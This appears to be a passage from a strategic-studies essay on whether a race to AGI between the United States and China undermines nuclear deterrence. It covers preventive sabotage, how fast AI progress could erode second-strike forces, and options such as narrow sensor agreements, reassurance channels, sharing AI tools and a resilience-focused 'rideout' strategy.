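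Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to secret sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they call a "dangerously unstable situation". A state would then have to choose between accepting its rival's progress and openly bombing a nuclear power. Ordinary efforts to protect AI companies from hackers keep dangerous models away from criminals, but they could also remove a state's least dangerous ways to stop a rival.

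The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, published in January 2026, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence altogether, arguing that the first state to build AGI gains an advantage so large and lasting that both sides must race. A state might release an unfinished and unsafe system just to be first. The article calls the present period a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is dangerous but fear the other side's success more. Each has a reason to ignore the danger because everyone shares the risk but only the winner gets the advantage.

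This explains why sabotage threats might fail to stop a race, but it assumes that the winner gets everything. Almost any risk looks acceptable if losing is as bad as extinction. But losing is much less terrible for a state that keeps enough nuclear weapons to protect its independence, so that state has little reason to take a large risk of catastrophe. Goldstein and Salib's question therefore has to be answered first. A state that is behind has a reason to slow down if its second-strike force is secure, but a reason to race or attack if it doubts that.

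### Slow spread and fast progress

Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly so that states would have time to learn to live with them and understand the limits they impose. Up to 1981, one new state had acquired them every five years on average, and he did not expect that pace to change much.

The superpowers did need time. They did not set up a direct line between their capitals until 1963, fourteen years after the first Soviet test and several months after the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty limiting missile defences took another nine years.

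AI might allow much less time. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the old pace, the 16 years China took to get a secure second-strike force would shrink to about 19 months. China could not have built its submarines that fast, nor could its leaders have learned ten times as quickly from a crisis. Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that such a fast takeoff is very uncertain but could really change the prospects for deterrence.

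The change may be slower. Rendall and colleagues note sceptics' argument that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. The rival may also steal the leader's methods. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes Edward Geist's view that AI may help states deceive their enemies, which would help deterrence survive.

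A preventive attack depends on what leaders expect, and their expectations can change much faster than their armed forces. A single demonstration could persuade a government that its submarines will be safe for only two more years, even if they would be safe for twenty. Waltz's proviso is therefore a more serious problem for AI than the number of nuclear states is. The slow spread of nuclear weapons gave governments time to find out which of their fears were exaggerated.

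### Restraint, warning and shared access

States could try to restrain the whole AI race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game models to show that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the abilities that make AI dangerous and nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped.

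A narrower agreement might be easier to keep. The United States and China could promise not to put large numbers of submarine-tracking sensors near each other's patrol areas, or they could limit interceptors in orbit. They could verify much of this with satellites and ships. Such an agreement would not limit software that makes better use of existing sensors, but it would make it harder for either country to use a lead in AI to disarm the other.

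Warning is useful if it leaves a state time to adapt, as it probably would for missile trucks. Submarines take much longer to replace, so the state may learn only how long it has left to act. In that case reassurance matters as much as warning, and the leading state would have to offer it before its rival panicked. It could send such messages through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026, but the channel could not prove that they were true.

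The leader could also share some of its AI. Sagan considered whether the United States should give new nuclear states advanced warning systems, but he expected it to hold back for fear of seeming to approve of their nuclear weapons. AI could at least ease the recipients' fear of exposing their weaknesses, since they could run the software on their own computers and keep the results private. But a program that shows China how to find its own submarines may also help it find American ones. Tools for repairing faults in command networks would be safer to share, though they too might help an attacker.

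The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent for sharing on a larger scale. The United States proposed it in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Waltz was surprised that Americans had ever expected the plan to stop Moscow from building a bomb. A state that is behind will distrust any plan that lets the leader keep its advantage until everyone else has accepted controls.

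A state can also reduce the danger on its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whoever is ahead. It would do this by becoming more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The same approach would suit Russia or China. A government that adds a different kind of hidden missile or repairs its command links does not have to trust its rival's promises, and it has less reason to attack a data centre. The rival should welcome this if it wants only to be safe, but it may object if it had hoped to use its lead.
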